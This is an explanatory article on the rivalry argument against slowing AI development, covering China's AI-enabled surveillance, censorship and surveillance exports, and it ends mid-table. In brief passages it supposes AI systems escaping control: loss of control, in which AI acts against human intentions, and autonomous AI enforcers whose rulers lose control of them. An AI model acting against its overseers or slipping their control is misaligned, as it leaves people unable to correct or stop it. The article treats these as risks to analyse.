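# Fear of authoritarian AI as an argument against slowing AI development

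## The case against slowing AI in outline

The rivalry argument holds that a democracy should not slow its development of artificial intelligence (AI) because an authoritarian state would then lead and shape the future. An authoritarian state is one with little political competition and few checks on its rulers. Many politicians, company executives and analysts in the United States oppose slowing AI for this reason. The argument is nearly always about China, which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs, though some versions add Russia.

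On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. When a reporter raised the idea with President Donald Trump the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge to China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, wanted action to slow the pace. By that Tuesday, Johnson was saying that a moratorium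 would cost the country its competitive edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### What slowing means

Slowing is any measure that makes AI development slower than it could be, from safety rules to a full halt, and people on opposite sides of the dispute often have different measures in mind. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. Pacing means deliberately developing AI below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. Amodei asked for pacing, and wrote that "progress will still seem fast". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had made a weaker request. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers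 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Johnson's reason for rejecting a moratorium does not by itself justify rejecting pacing or building these tools.

Most proposals to slow AI concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Building such a model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model is. A pause could therefore apply to every training run above some threshold of computation.

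Chips are also physical goods, so a government can try to keep them from a rival through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a block would support a slowdown, because the less compute China has, the more time American companies can spend on safety before a Chinese company catches up.

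However, developers can partly get around chip limits through distillation and open-weight models. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities, so a company short of compute can use it to partly catch up. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone in any country can download, run and modify. Both were under debate in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026) noted that Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while insisting that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

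A country's "lead" in AI can mean how far ahead it is in the ability of its best models, in its stock of compute, or in how widely its firms and agencies use AI. Slowing the training of frontier models directly affects only the lead in model ability.

### The argument in five claims

Speakers usually compress the rivalry argument into a sentence about China winning. Written out, it contains five claims.

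1. AI strengthens authoritarian control. It helps rulers watch, predict and suppress the people they govern.
2. The leading country shapes how others use AI, through the products it sells, the technical standards it sets or the pressure it can apply.
3. An authoritarian lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.
4. Slowing would forfeit the lead.
5. No reliable joint slowdown is available, so a country that slows must do it alone.

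Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, and the consequences differ.

If claim one is false because AI gives rulers little that informers and police files did not already give them, a Chinese lead would still matter for trade and war, but the specifically political reason to fear it would disappear. Claim one could also be true without supporting the argument. If surveillance works well on models China already has, faster American progress at the frontier does not help the people under surveillance, and the case for speed depends on what a lead would add.

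The second claim is that an authoritarian lead in AI would also threaten people in other countries. Without this claim, the lead would mainly harm people who already live under authoritarian rule. Supporters describe two ways the threat could spread. Other governments could buy Chinese systems and adopt Chinese practices along with them, or a country with much stronger AI could coerce the rest. Evidence about camera exports is relevant to the first route but hardly to the second.

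The third claim is a comparison, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about it. The main danger to weigh against an authoritarian lead is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Supporters of the rivalry argument respond that an authoritarian lead could result in lock-in, in which a set of rulers or values becomes very hard to remove, possibly for good. Making the comparison requires judging how much slowing raises the chance of an authoritarian lead, how much it lowers the chance of losing control, and how bad each would be. If the third claim fails, slowing is right even if it means losing the lead, and even if no other country joins in.

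Claim four depends on the size of the lead. A six-month pause would leave a country with a two-year lead still ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead behind unless its rival slowed as well. If the claim fails, because the lead is wide or because export controls keep it wide, the United States can slow by itself up to the size of that lead and stay in front. Much then depends on the measure proposed. Testing rules that add weeks to a release would use up far less of the lead than a halt of several years, though opponents often make the same argument against both.

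If claim five fails, the size of the lead hardly matters, since two countries that slow together can keep their relative positions. The obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Companies face this dilemma first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single company could risk slowing alone. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, was unpersuaded and told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

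The problem is harder between countries. Anthropic concluded, in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quoted, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts thought Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were unlikely to agree on one at their September 2026 meeting. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, was more hopeful, telling American television that "mutual slowing" should be easy to arrange if Chinese developers saw the same dangers. Claim five holds only if an agreement is close to impossible, which is a stronger condition than its being unlikely this month.

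A chain of five claims is weaker than it sounds. If each claim is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. Supporters can fairly reply that the claims are not independent, and that if the outcome is permanent tyranny, a one-in-three chance is enough to act on. But people who fear loss of control can make the same reply, which brings the dispute back to claim three.

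Someone who accepts the fear can still support a slowdown. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", a line that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted. He also described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Eight months later he asked for a slowdown. His position is consistent if export controls can protect the lead or if governments can coordinate, that is, if claim four or claim five is false.

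### A political fear inside an ordinary rivalry

The rivalry argument, as defined here, is a political argument about which system of government shapes the future. It is usually accompanied by an economic worry that Chinese firms will take the markets and profits, and a military worry that China will have the better weapons. Great powers have these two worries about each other whatever their systems of government. Someone who would still object to China leading in AI if it became a democracy is therefore making an argument about competition.

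In the remarks that Superville and Tang reported, neither Trump nor Johnson mentioned political systems. Trump talked about winning and Johnson about national security. Both may well hold the political view too, but these remarks don't depend on it. The difference matters because each kind of claim needs different evidence. Market shares bear on the economic worry, and deployed weapons on the military one. The political claim needs evidence that AI keeps rulers in power and that their methods spread. A Chinese firm that sells a cheap and popular chatbot abroad has won business, but that alone doesn't show that anybody has become less free.

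The kinds overlap only when a state is far enough ahead in weapons to impose its political system on others. Military power is then how claim two comes true. An argument of this form has to show that China's lead would be large enough for coercion, which is a much stronger claim than that China would be ahead.

### How the argument took shape

An early piece of evidence is the national AI plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan had separate headings for international competition, economic growth and social policy. Under social policy, the drafters wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would play an "irreplaceable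 role" in keeping society stable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Managing the State* presents the plan and China's "social credit system", a scheme for monitoring and rating behaviour, as parts of a wider process of political control.

The plan is good evidence of what Chinese officials wanted from AI in 2017, and so of intent under claim one, but it is not evidence that the tools work. In the same document, officials also admitted that China lagged in high-end chips and core algorithms, warned about privacy, and called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

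Eric Schmidt used such material to make an argument about the world order. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body. In a 2021 essay for Project Syndicate, which The Wire China republished, he described a "contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism" with AI underlying it. His mechanism for claim two is that China pays for digital infrastructure abroad, exports its surveillance tools and seeks to set global standards, while its growth makes its "techno-authoritarian model" attractive to autocrats and tempting to fragile democracies. Schmidt cited no country that had changed in this way. He also combined the three kinds of rivalry in one sentence, writing that China uses AI to extend its influence, surpass American economic and military power, and "lock down domestic stability".

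In 2021, Schmidt called for investment and alliances, though he still wanted to work with China on health care and climate change. His essay did not argue against slowing AI development because nobody in it proposed doing so. On March 22, 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols.

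Schmidt raised the obvious objection about China within about two weeks. He told an Australian newspaper that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. In the same interview, he also said that the concerns "could be understated" and worried about a race to the bottom. His case against the pause rested on claims four and five.

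The organisers had an answer to both. They had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", so Schmidt's objection applies only if China would stay out or cheat. They also denied claim four outright. The Future of Life Institute staff wrote that six months was not long enough for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control. They gave no estimate of the American lead to support the claim about catching up, and Schmidt, as Prakash reported him, gave none against it.

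Days later the Chinese government proposed rules that would require companies to pass an official security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. A columnist at Fortune (2023) noted the irony that China was now limiting itself. The rules are some evidence against the view that China would develop AI without restraint. But they covered services to the public, whereas the open letter was about training, and a state can censor its chatbots strictly while building stronger models as fast as it can.

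A fiercer version of the argument appeared about a year after the letter, when the historian Arthur Herman wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that the real AI threat came from Beijing and not from Silicon Valley. He contrasted American calls for a moratorium with a Chinese state that he said had "the will and the means to transform the world", whereas the Soviet Union had only the will. Herman cites surveillance of the Uighur minority in Xinjiang, drone swarms and genetic weapons, but he does not explain which of these a faster American AI industry would prevent.

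Altman gave the idea its best-known form in July 2024 in *Who will control the future of AI?*, an article for The Washington Post. He wrote that the future would belong either to a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies or to an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option". He warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to "cement and expand their power". If they took the lead, he wrote, they would force American companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. He asked for four things: better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He applied claim two to democracies, writing that leading in AI was also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds".

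Altman did not discuss a slowdown in the article, but his two options leave little room for one. They differ only in who holds the technology, and neither includes a future in which nobody controls it. He did not explain how a lead in AI would let a foreign government compel American companies. His fourth request left open a small possibility of a joint arrangement, since it included a continuing dialogue with China and a possible AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, replied the same day that better security and export controls were welcome but insufficient.

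Two years later, Altman had changed his position. In July 2026 he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and in September he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". Chinese experts who spoke to Qi saw little difference between the American camps, saying that both those who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop were trying to contain China.

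## How AI can strengthen authoritarian rule

The two main threats to authoritarian rulers are a public revolt and a coup by their own officials. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes the traditional responses as repression, which means arresting or purging opponents, and co-optation, which means spending public money to win over the population or a narrow elite. Rulers who do not know who is dangerous arrest harmless people, which makes new enemies, and buy off people who would never have rebelled. Surveillance helps rulers avoid these mistakes. Research the paper cites suggests that a government with better surveillance can keep the public equally quiet with less spending.

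The first claim of the rivalry argument is that AI strengthens this kind of control. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives a careful version of this claim, in which AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and sharply cuts the cost and labour of watching a population, but does not create those practices. Whether this supports a race to build the best models depends on which parts of the work of control need frontier AI.

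### From collecting data to punishing people

AI-enabled control depends on data, much of which comes from ordinary services. In China, smart-city projects, transport networks and payment systems all feed records into the surveillance apparatus, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026). Combining these records is harder than collecting them. Chinese provincial police forces were notorious for keeping separate, incompatible databases, and netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* describes a 2017 "smart policing" campaign that pushed them to digitise and merge their data. In a RAND study, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) found that Xi Jinping had centralised political authority over internal security, but that the bureaucracy carrying it out was still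 not unified. They call AI a workaround for this fragmentation.

The next step is to attach names to the data. Police officers used to do this by watching footage and asking around. Facial-recognition software compares each face in an image with a database, so a few people can cover a very large population. In August 2018 a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites this contract as an example of the scale on which Chinese police buy the technology.

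Police can use AI to try to predict who will cause trouble, or where. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that flags an incident as it begins and warns the police. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection. Over the previous year, private and state institutions across China had proposed similar systems, which would use data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. Patents and proposals show what the designers want, but they don't measure how often the predictions are right.

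Censorship works alongside surveillance, and Karpa and colleagues explain it using three mechanisms from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Fear of punishment deters people from sharing forbidden material. Friction makes the material slow or awkward to reach, such as by blocking a website or pushing it down the search results. Flooding buries it under material that suits the government. AI can help with all three, since software can identify the author of a post, sort millions of posts by topic and write new ones in bulk. Chinese censors have concentrated on removing posts that could lead to collective action, and the government can learn from the criticism they leave up.

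The last step is to punish or reward. Beraja and colleagues place this step in a history of repression that moves from brute force to propaganda and censorship, and then to incentives aimed at individuals. A ruler who can predict each person's behaviour does not need to frighten everyone equally.

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants to give each person a risk score. The authorities then detain people because of patterns in their behaviour, without having to show that they committed a specific crime. This account comes from Fergus Ryan, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with the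 civil society alliance CIVICUS.

IJOP is the clearest case of AI-assisted repression, and three of its features matter for the rivalry argument. It dates from the late 2010s, before large language models, so it did not depend on anything that would now count as frontier AI. It also relies on people, since informants supply part of its data and police officers carry out the detentions. Finally, it can be effective without being accurate. If the authorities are willing to detain many innocent people, and no independent court will hear their complaints, mistaken scores do the authorities little harm, and the fear of being flagged still keeps everyone else obedient.

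### Police and soldiers who can refuse

So far, AI has only made existing work cheaper. Some writers fear a larger change, in which rulers no longer need the consent of the people who enforce their orders. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* quotes the argument that today's autocracies need humans to carry out repression, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. On this argument, an autocracy that ran on AI would have no such limit. Refusals by soldiers have helped decide who governs. The coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, for example, collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If machines could carry out such orders, a regime might last much longer, which is one route to lock-in.

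Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security researcher Bruce Schneier on how AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. A dictator needs censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom might steal, lie or conspire. The most capable are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyalty over talent, and their states are governed badly as a result. AI could help them avoid this trade-off by letting them monitor subordinates more closely or replace them.

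Monitoring needs less advanced technology. An AI system can flag a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule without relying on an informant with his own interests. Officials can slow a ruler down by delaying orders, leaking documents or refusing to cooperate. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects autocrats with AI surveillance to find and remove these officials. Such monitoring affects coups as much as protests, since plotters in the government also need to meet, talk and move money.

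AI is still far from replacing the people who enforce a regime's orders. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". Somebody still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. AI has fully replaced people only where the whole task is digital, such as deleting a post. Chinese police now use robots for modest duties. In the summer of 2026, the robots were patrolling a Beijing park with cameras and directing traffic in Shenzhen.

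The possibility that AI could replace police officers is the part of claim one that gives the best reason to care about frontier AI. Police have had facial recognition for a decade, but replacing officers would take AI far more capable and reliable than what they use today. People who fear that replacement therefore have a reason to care which country develops such AI first, unlike people who are mainly worried about cameras in Xinjiang.

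*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Human officials obey partly because they have careers, families and a fear of prison. An AI agent has none of these, so a ruler cannot threaten it, and "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. AI would also reduce the value of human labour and leave the regime with many redundant and angry citizens. On this view, a ruler who replaces the police with AI no longer risks a mutiny but may lose control of the machines.

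The objection depends on AI remaining hard to align. If developers learn to build systems that reliably do what their owner wants, dictators can use that knowledge too, and the obedient enforcer becomes possible. Even then, the ruler would depend on the engineers who maintain the system. They would be fewer than the police officers they replaced, which could make them easier to watch, but each would have much more power to sabotage the regime.

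### Facial recognition and protest

Few people have measured whether AI reduces unrest. Beraja and three other economists did so for facial recognition in China. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. The episodes included protests, demands for aid or new leaders, and threats such as calls for a boycott. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security agencies. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

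Their first finding is that police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

But something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather as a source of chance variation in unrest. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one prefecture protest that day too, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. The economists used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere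 that day. The unrest explained by the weather also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation of unrest.

It is harder to measure the effect of AI on later protests. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem that AI causes unrest. The economists asked instead whether weather that normally brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have a lot of AI. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

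unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather, and "AI" is the stock of facial-recognition AI that the local police had bought by the previous quarter. In the baseline estimate, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a one-unit rise in protest-friendly weather therefore raises unrest by 0.92 units. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the rise is 0.69 units, or a quarter less. An equivalent increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by more than half. Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest.

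Prefectures that buy a lot of AI might have fewer protests simply because they are better governed. As a placebo test, the economists repeated the calculation with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which should not affect protests. The estimate was −0.04 and not statistically significant. They also found that a history of unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather.

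The main estimate is imprecise, though. In the baseline version it is significant only at the 10 per cent level rather than the usual 5 per cent, although it reaches 5 per cent with some other sets of controls. Its range of uncertainty also overlaps with the placebo's. The unrest data come from news reports, and China censors news, but the economists argue that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and they found very similar levels in counts from Radio Free Asia. The study is good evidence that police AI reduces unrest, but weaker evidence that it does so by a quarter.

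One year after buying AI, police departments were also hiring significantly fewer officers and assigning a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small example of AI replacing enforcers, though the remaining officers still made the arrests.

In the second half of the study, the economists examined firms that had won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, such a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and roughly half of these were for commercial customers. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places gained less. The police contractors also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a very low base, since the economists found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms. Police contracts can bring a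 firm money and large amounts of government data, which it can use to improve its other products.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. This also matters for claim four, because it weakens the hope that repression alone will keep China behind. Two years earlier, Karpa and colleagues had predicted that censorship would continue to hold back original research, but that surveillance data would help with methods that improve mainly by training on more data.

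In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023), Martin Beraja said that facial-recognition AI "is effective in chilling unrest". People who cite the study behind the article tend to leave out its caveat that Beraja and his coauthors do not think China's political stability rests primarily on AI "(yet)", or that Chinese AI innovation comes primarily from repression. The unrest they studied was local, and a tool that discourages a demonstration over unpaid wages may not stop a national uprising. In November 2022, after the government had been buying the technology for years, protests against covid lockdowns broke out across the country.

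### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

Facial recognition sorts and labels what cameras record. Large language models can read, summarise and write, so they can automate work that used to require educated staff. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an ASPI report published with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, examined how Chinese authorities and companies use these models. The researchers tested models and reviewed procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

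In China, censorship begins before a model reaches the public. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must exclude any source of training data in which "illegal or undesirable information" exceeds 5 per cent. They must check at least 4,000 items by hand from each data collection, and at least 96 per cent of these must pass. They must also test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Chinese regulations include subverting state power and harming the national image among the things that AI services must prevent.

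Earlier studies had mapped the censorship of text, so the ASPI team tested images. They assembled 200 pictures that were likely to trigger censorship, recorded how language models responded, and found censorship at several layers of the systems. Ryan said in the CIVICUS interview that an Alibaba model, when shown a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang, described people holding signs with "incorrect statements" based on "prejudice and lies". A fluent but false description can be harder to recognize as censorship than a deleted post, because the user may not realize that anything is missing. Because the team chose the pictures to provoke censorship, the test shows that it exists and what form it takes, but is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it.

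AI now handles much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which must by law censor their own platforms, also sell their censorship tools to smaller companies. But the ASPI team reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Internet users keep inventing euphemisms and memes, which human reviewers have to spot and feed back into the software. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce this dependence on human reviewers.

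Chinese authorities are introducing AI at every stage of criminal justice. Operations centres called City Brains, such as the one in Shanghai's Pudong district, process data from cameras, drones and sensors to identify suspects and track vehicles. The company iFlyTek developed the 206 System, which analyses evidence and recommends sentences. In some prisons, software monitors inmates' facial expressions. Ryan and colleagues warn that defendants will find it harder to appeal, because their lawyers cannot examine how a model reached its recommendation. Chinese judges already lack independence, so the larger effect may be on the judges. Recommended sentences would make it easy for Beijing to spot a local court that departs from them, which is the monitoring of subordinates that Gunitsky describes.

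Evidence from 2026 adds detail, but none of it is measured as carefully as in the facial-recognition study. In *AI-empowered safety*, written for the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji Jing (2026) sets out the Chinese government's case for AI policing. Criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, and Ji calls AI a main reason the country is becoming safer. The article does not compare places with more and less AI, so the fall could have other causes. Police do buy these systems for ordinary crime too, though, and many Chinese citizens may welcome them for that reason.

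Other evidence from 2026 points to gaps in China's use of AI for monitoring. A law on ethnic unity that took effect that summer forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity and requires officials to detect risks early. The state is funding language models to monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies see little profit in building them. But in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), Lopez and Ottinger report that commercial models would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. They conclude that the law demands more policing than AI can yet deliver.

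Governments do not need to build their own models for surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists abilities now available to anyone through commercial chatbots, including sorting texts, mapping social networks and writing code, and notes that state surveillance systems already use each of them. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects forbidden text and monitors the people who share it. American models can serve the same purpose. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that September that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with the Chinese government, that had misused Claude models.

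These cases make it harder to conclude from claim one that America should move fast. Supporters can argue, probably correctly, that today's censors fail at irony and minority languages because their models are not good enough, and that better models would close the gaps. But improvements spread across borders through misuse, distillation and open-weight models, so an American company that builds a model with a better grasp of irony may eventually help Chinese censors too. Faster progress protects the people under surveillance only if their government can't use the better models.

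### What still depends on people

In China, digital control adds to an older system of human surveillance. PRIO describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials, community police stations and surveillance operatives that has long been part of everyday life. These people know who has a grudge, who has a visitor and who has stopped going to work. Some of this knowledge is entered into platforms such as IJOP, but much of it is not. The places with the most cameras may also have the most committees, so it is difficult to say how much AI contributes to China's stability.

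Local officials are also a source of error. Beijing judges them by whether they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them a reason to manipulate the figures. An AI system trained on their reports will learn from the manipulated figures. Rinaldi and Mei warn that AI meant to eliminate vulnerabilities in Chinese internal security may create new ones.

Social credit, one part of China's system, is a loose collection of blacklists, business records and local trials, and much of it is ordinary record-keeping. China has no single national score for its citizens. The best-known part of social credit is a court blacklist of people who have failed to comply with judgments, usually by not paying a debt, and who then cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities experimented with points for residents, but these schemes were local and mostly had minor consequences. Outsiders have often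 exaggerated social credit, describing an AI that gives every Chinese citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* repeats a form of this claim when it names social credit as an example of mass surveillance AI that collects data for "behavioral scoring".

The social credit blacklists can still be unjust, and a government could use them against its critics. But social credit uses little AI, so IJOP and the facial-recognition contracts are much better evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian rule.

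### Whether AI misleads dictators

The limits so far are practical, and better technology might remove some of them. In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace raised the deeper objection that AI can reinforce an authoritarian ruler's mistakes. Rulers in a democracy learn about their mistakes from elections, a free press and open criticism. Authoritarian rulers have suppressed these sources and may hope that AI can replace them by working out from data what people want and which policies are failing. But people under such a regime hide their opinions and officials report good news, so a model that learns from the data will repeat the regime's own assumptions and make them look like objective science. The ruler becomes more confident, acts on the error and produces more data that seem to confirm it.

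According to the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people who fear punishment change what they say and do. The more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain, and the worse the AI performs. AI would then work least well for the rulers who rely most on repression.

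Predicting who is a threat would be difficult even with honest data, because real threats are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of ten million are planning an uprising. A system that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everybody else would be very good by the standards of such systems. It would still flag about 100,000 harmless people along with 900 plotters, so more than 99 per cent of the people on its list would be innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the regime's problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". The regime can set a low threshold for suspicion, which punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, or a high one, which misses real opponents.

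They argue that China swings between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it. Their example is the zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced rigid lockdowns for nearly three years, until crowds protested in November 2022 with blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find. On December 7, Beijing announced that it would relax the rules broadly. The episode fits the pattern, but it mostly involved people enforcing a health policy, so it is only indirect evidence about predictive AI.

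Supporters of claim one have several replies, the most uncomfortable of which concerns Xinjiang. The calibration dilemma constrains a regime only if punishing innocent people hurts the regime itself. When the victims are a minority with little power and few allies among the majority, the authorities may accept 100,000 false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves agree that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise in the short run.

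The information problem also affects some tasks much more than others. People can hide their opinion of the president much more easily than their face or the location of their phone. A system that places somebody at a protest does not depend on people giving honest opinions, and Beraja and colleagues found less unrest where police had bought this kind of technology. The three political scientists' argument is stronger for AI as a guide to policy than for AI as a tool for finding people. Even in policy, rulers can reduce the problem by leaving some criticism online, as Chinese censors have done, or by training models on uncensored text from abroad.

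Ryan told CIVICUS that the chilling effect of surveillance may matter as much as its direct use, because people censor themselves when they think somebody may be listening. Even an inaccurate system will deter many people if the public believes it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and want democratic activists to expose it by explaining how often such systems fail. If they are right, exaggerated accounts of Chinese AI help the Chinese government deter dissent.

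A misled dictator would not necessarily be weaker. A ruler can misjudge the economy or a foreign crisis for years while the police keep finding and detaining his opponents. Farrell, Newman and Wallace thought that AI would make dictators more dangerous, because a ruler who trusts a distorted picture of the world is more likely to make reckless decisions, including about war.

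## How Chinese surveillance tools and AI models spread abroad

So far, the people at risk from AI-assisted repression have lived under the government that uses the tools. The second claim of the rivalry argument is that the danger extends to other countries. China could spread its methods without coercion in three ways. It already sells surveillance equipment to foreign governments and releases AI models that carry its censorship, and it is trying to write its preferences into technical standards. It is harder to tell whether these products also spread China's political system, and whether fewer people would want them if American companies built better frontier models.

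### Who buys surveillance AI

The four economists who measured the effect of facial recognition on Chinese protests have also studied its export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. The economists started with the sources of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, then searched for deals by every company in that report and by 2,878 surveillance firms listed in a financial database. A typical deal is the "safe city" system that Huawei sold to Laos in 2015. Few companies disclose prices, but the median of those the economists found was about $22 million.

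China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals compared with 215 for the United States. Because big exporters tend to sell more of everything, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one sold the technology to the other. China's edge over other exporters in the likelihood of a sale was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other technologies, where it had almost no edge once they accounted for distance and the size of each economy. They attribute this difference partly to the benefits that firms gain from Chinese police contracts.

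They then divided the buyers by Polity score, a rating of political systems from −10 to 10, and counted countries below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. The averages below come from their summary of the 100 largest economies, except for the row on other sellers, which is the remainder after subtracting China and the United States.

| Average number of surveillance AI deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
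|---|---|---|
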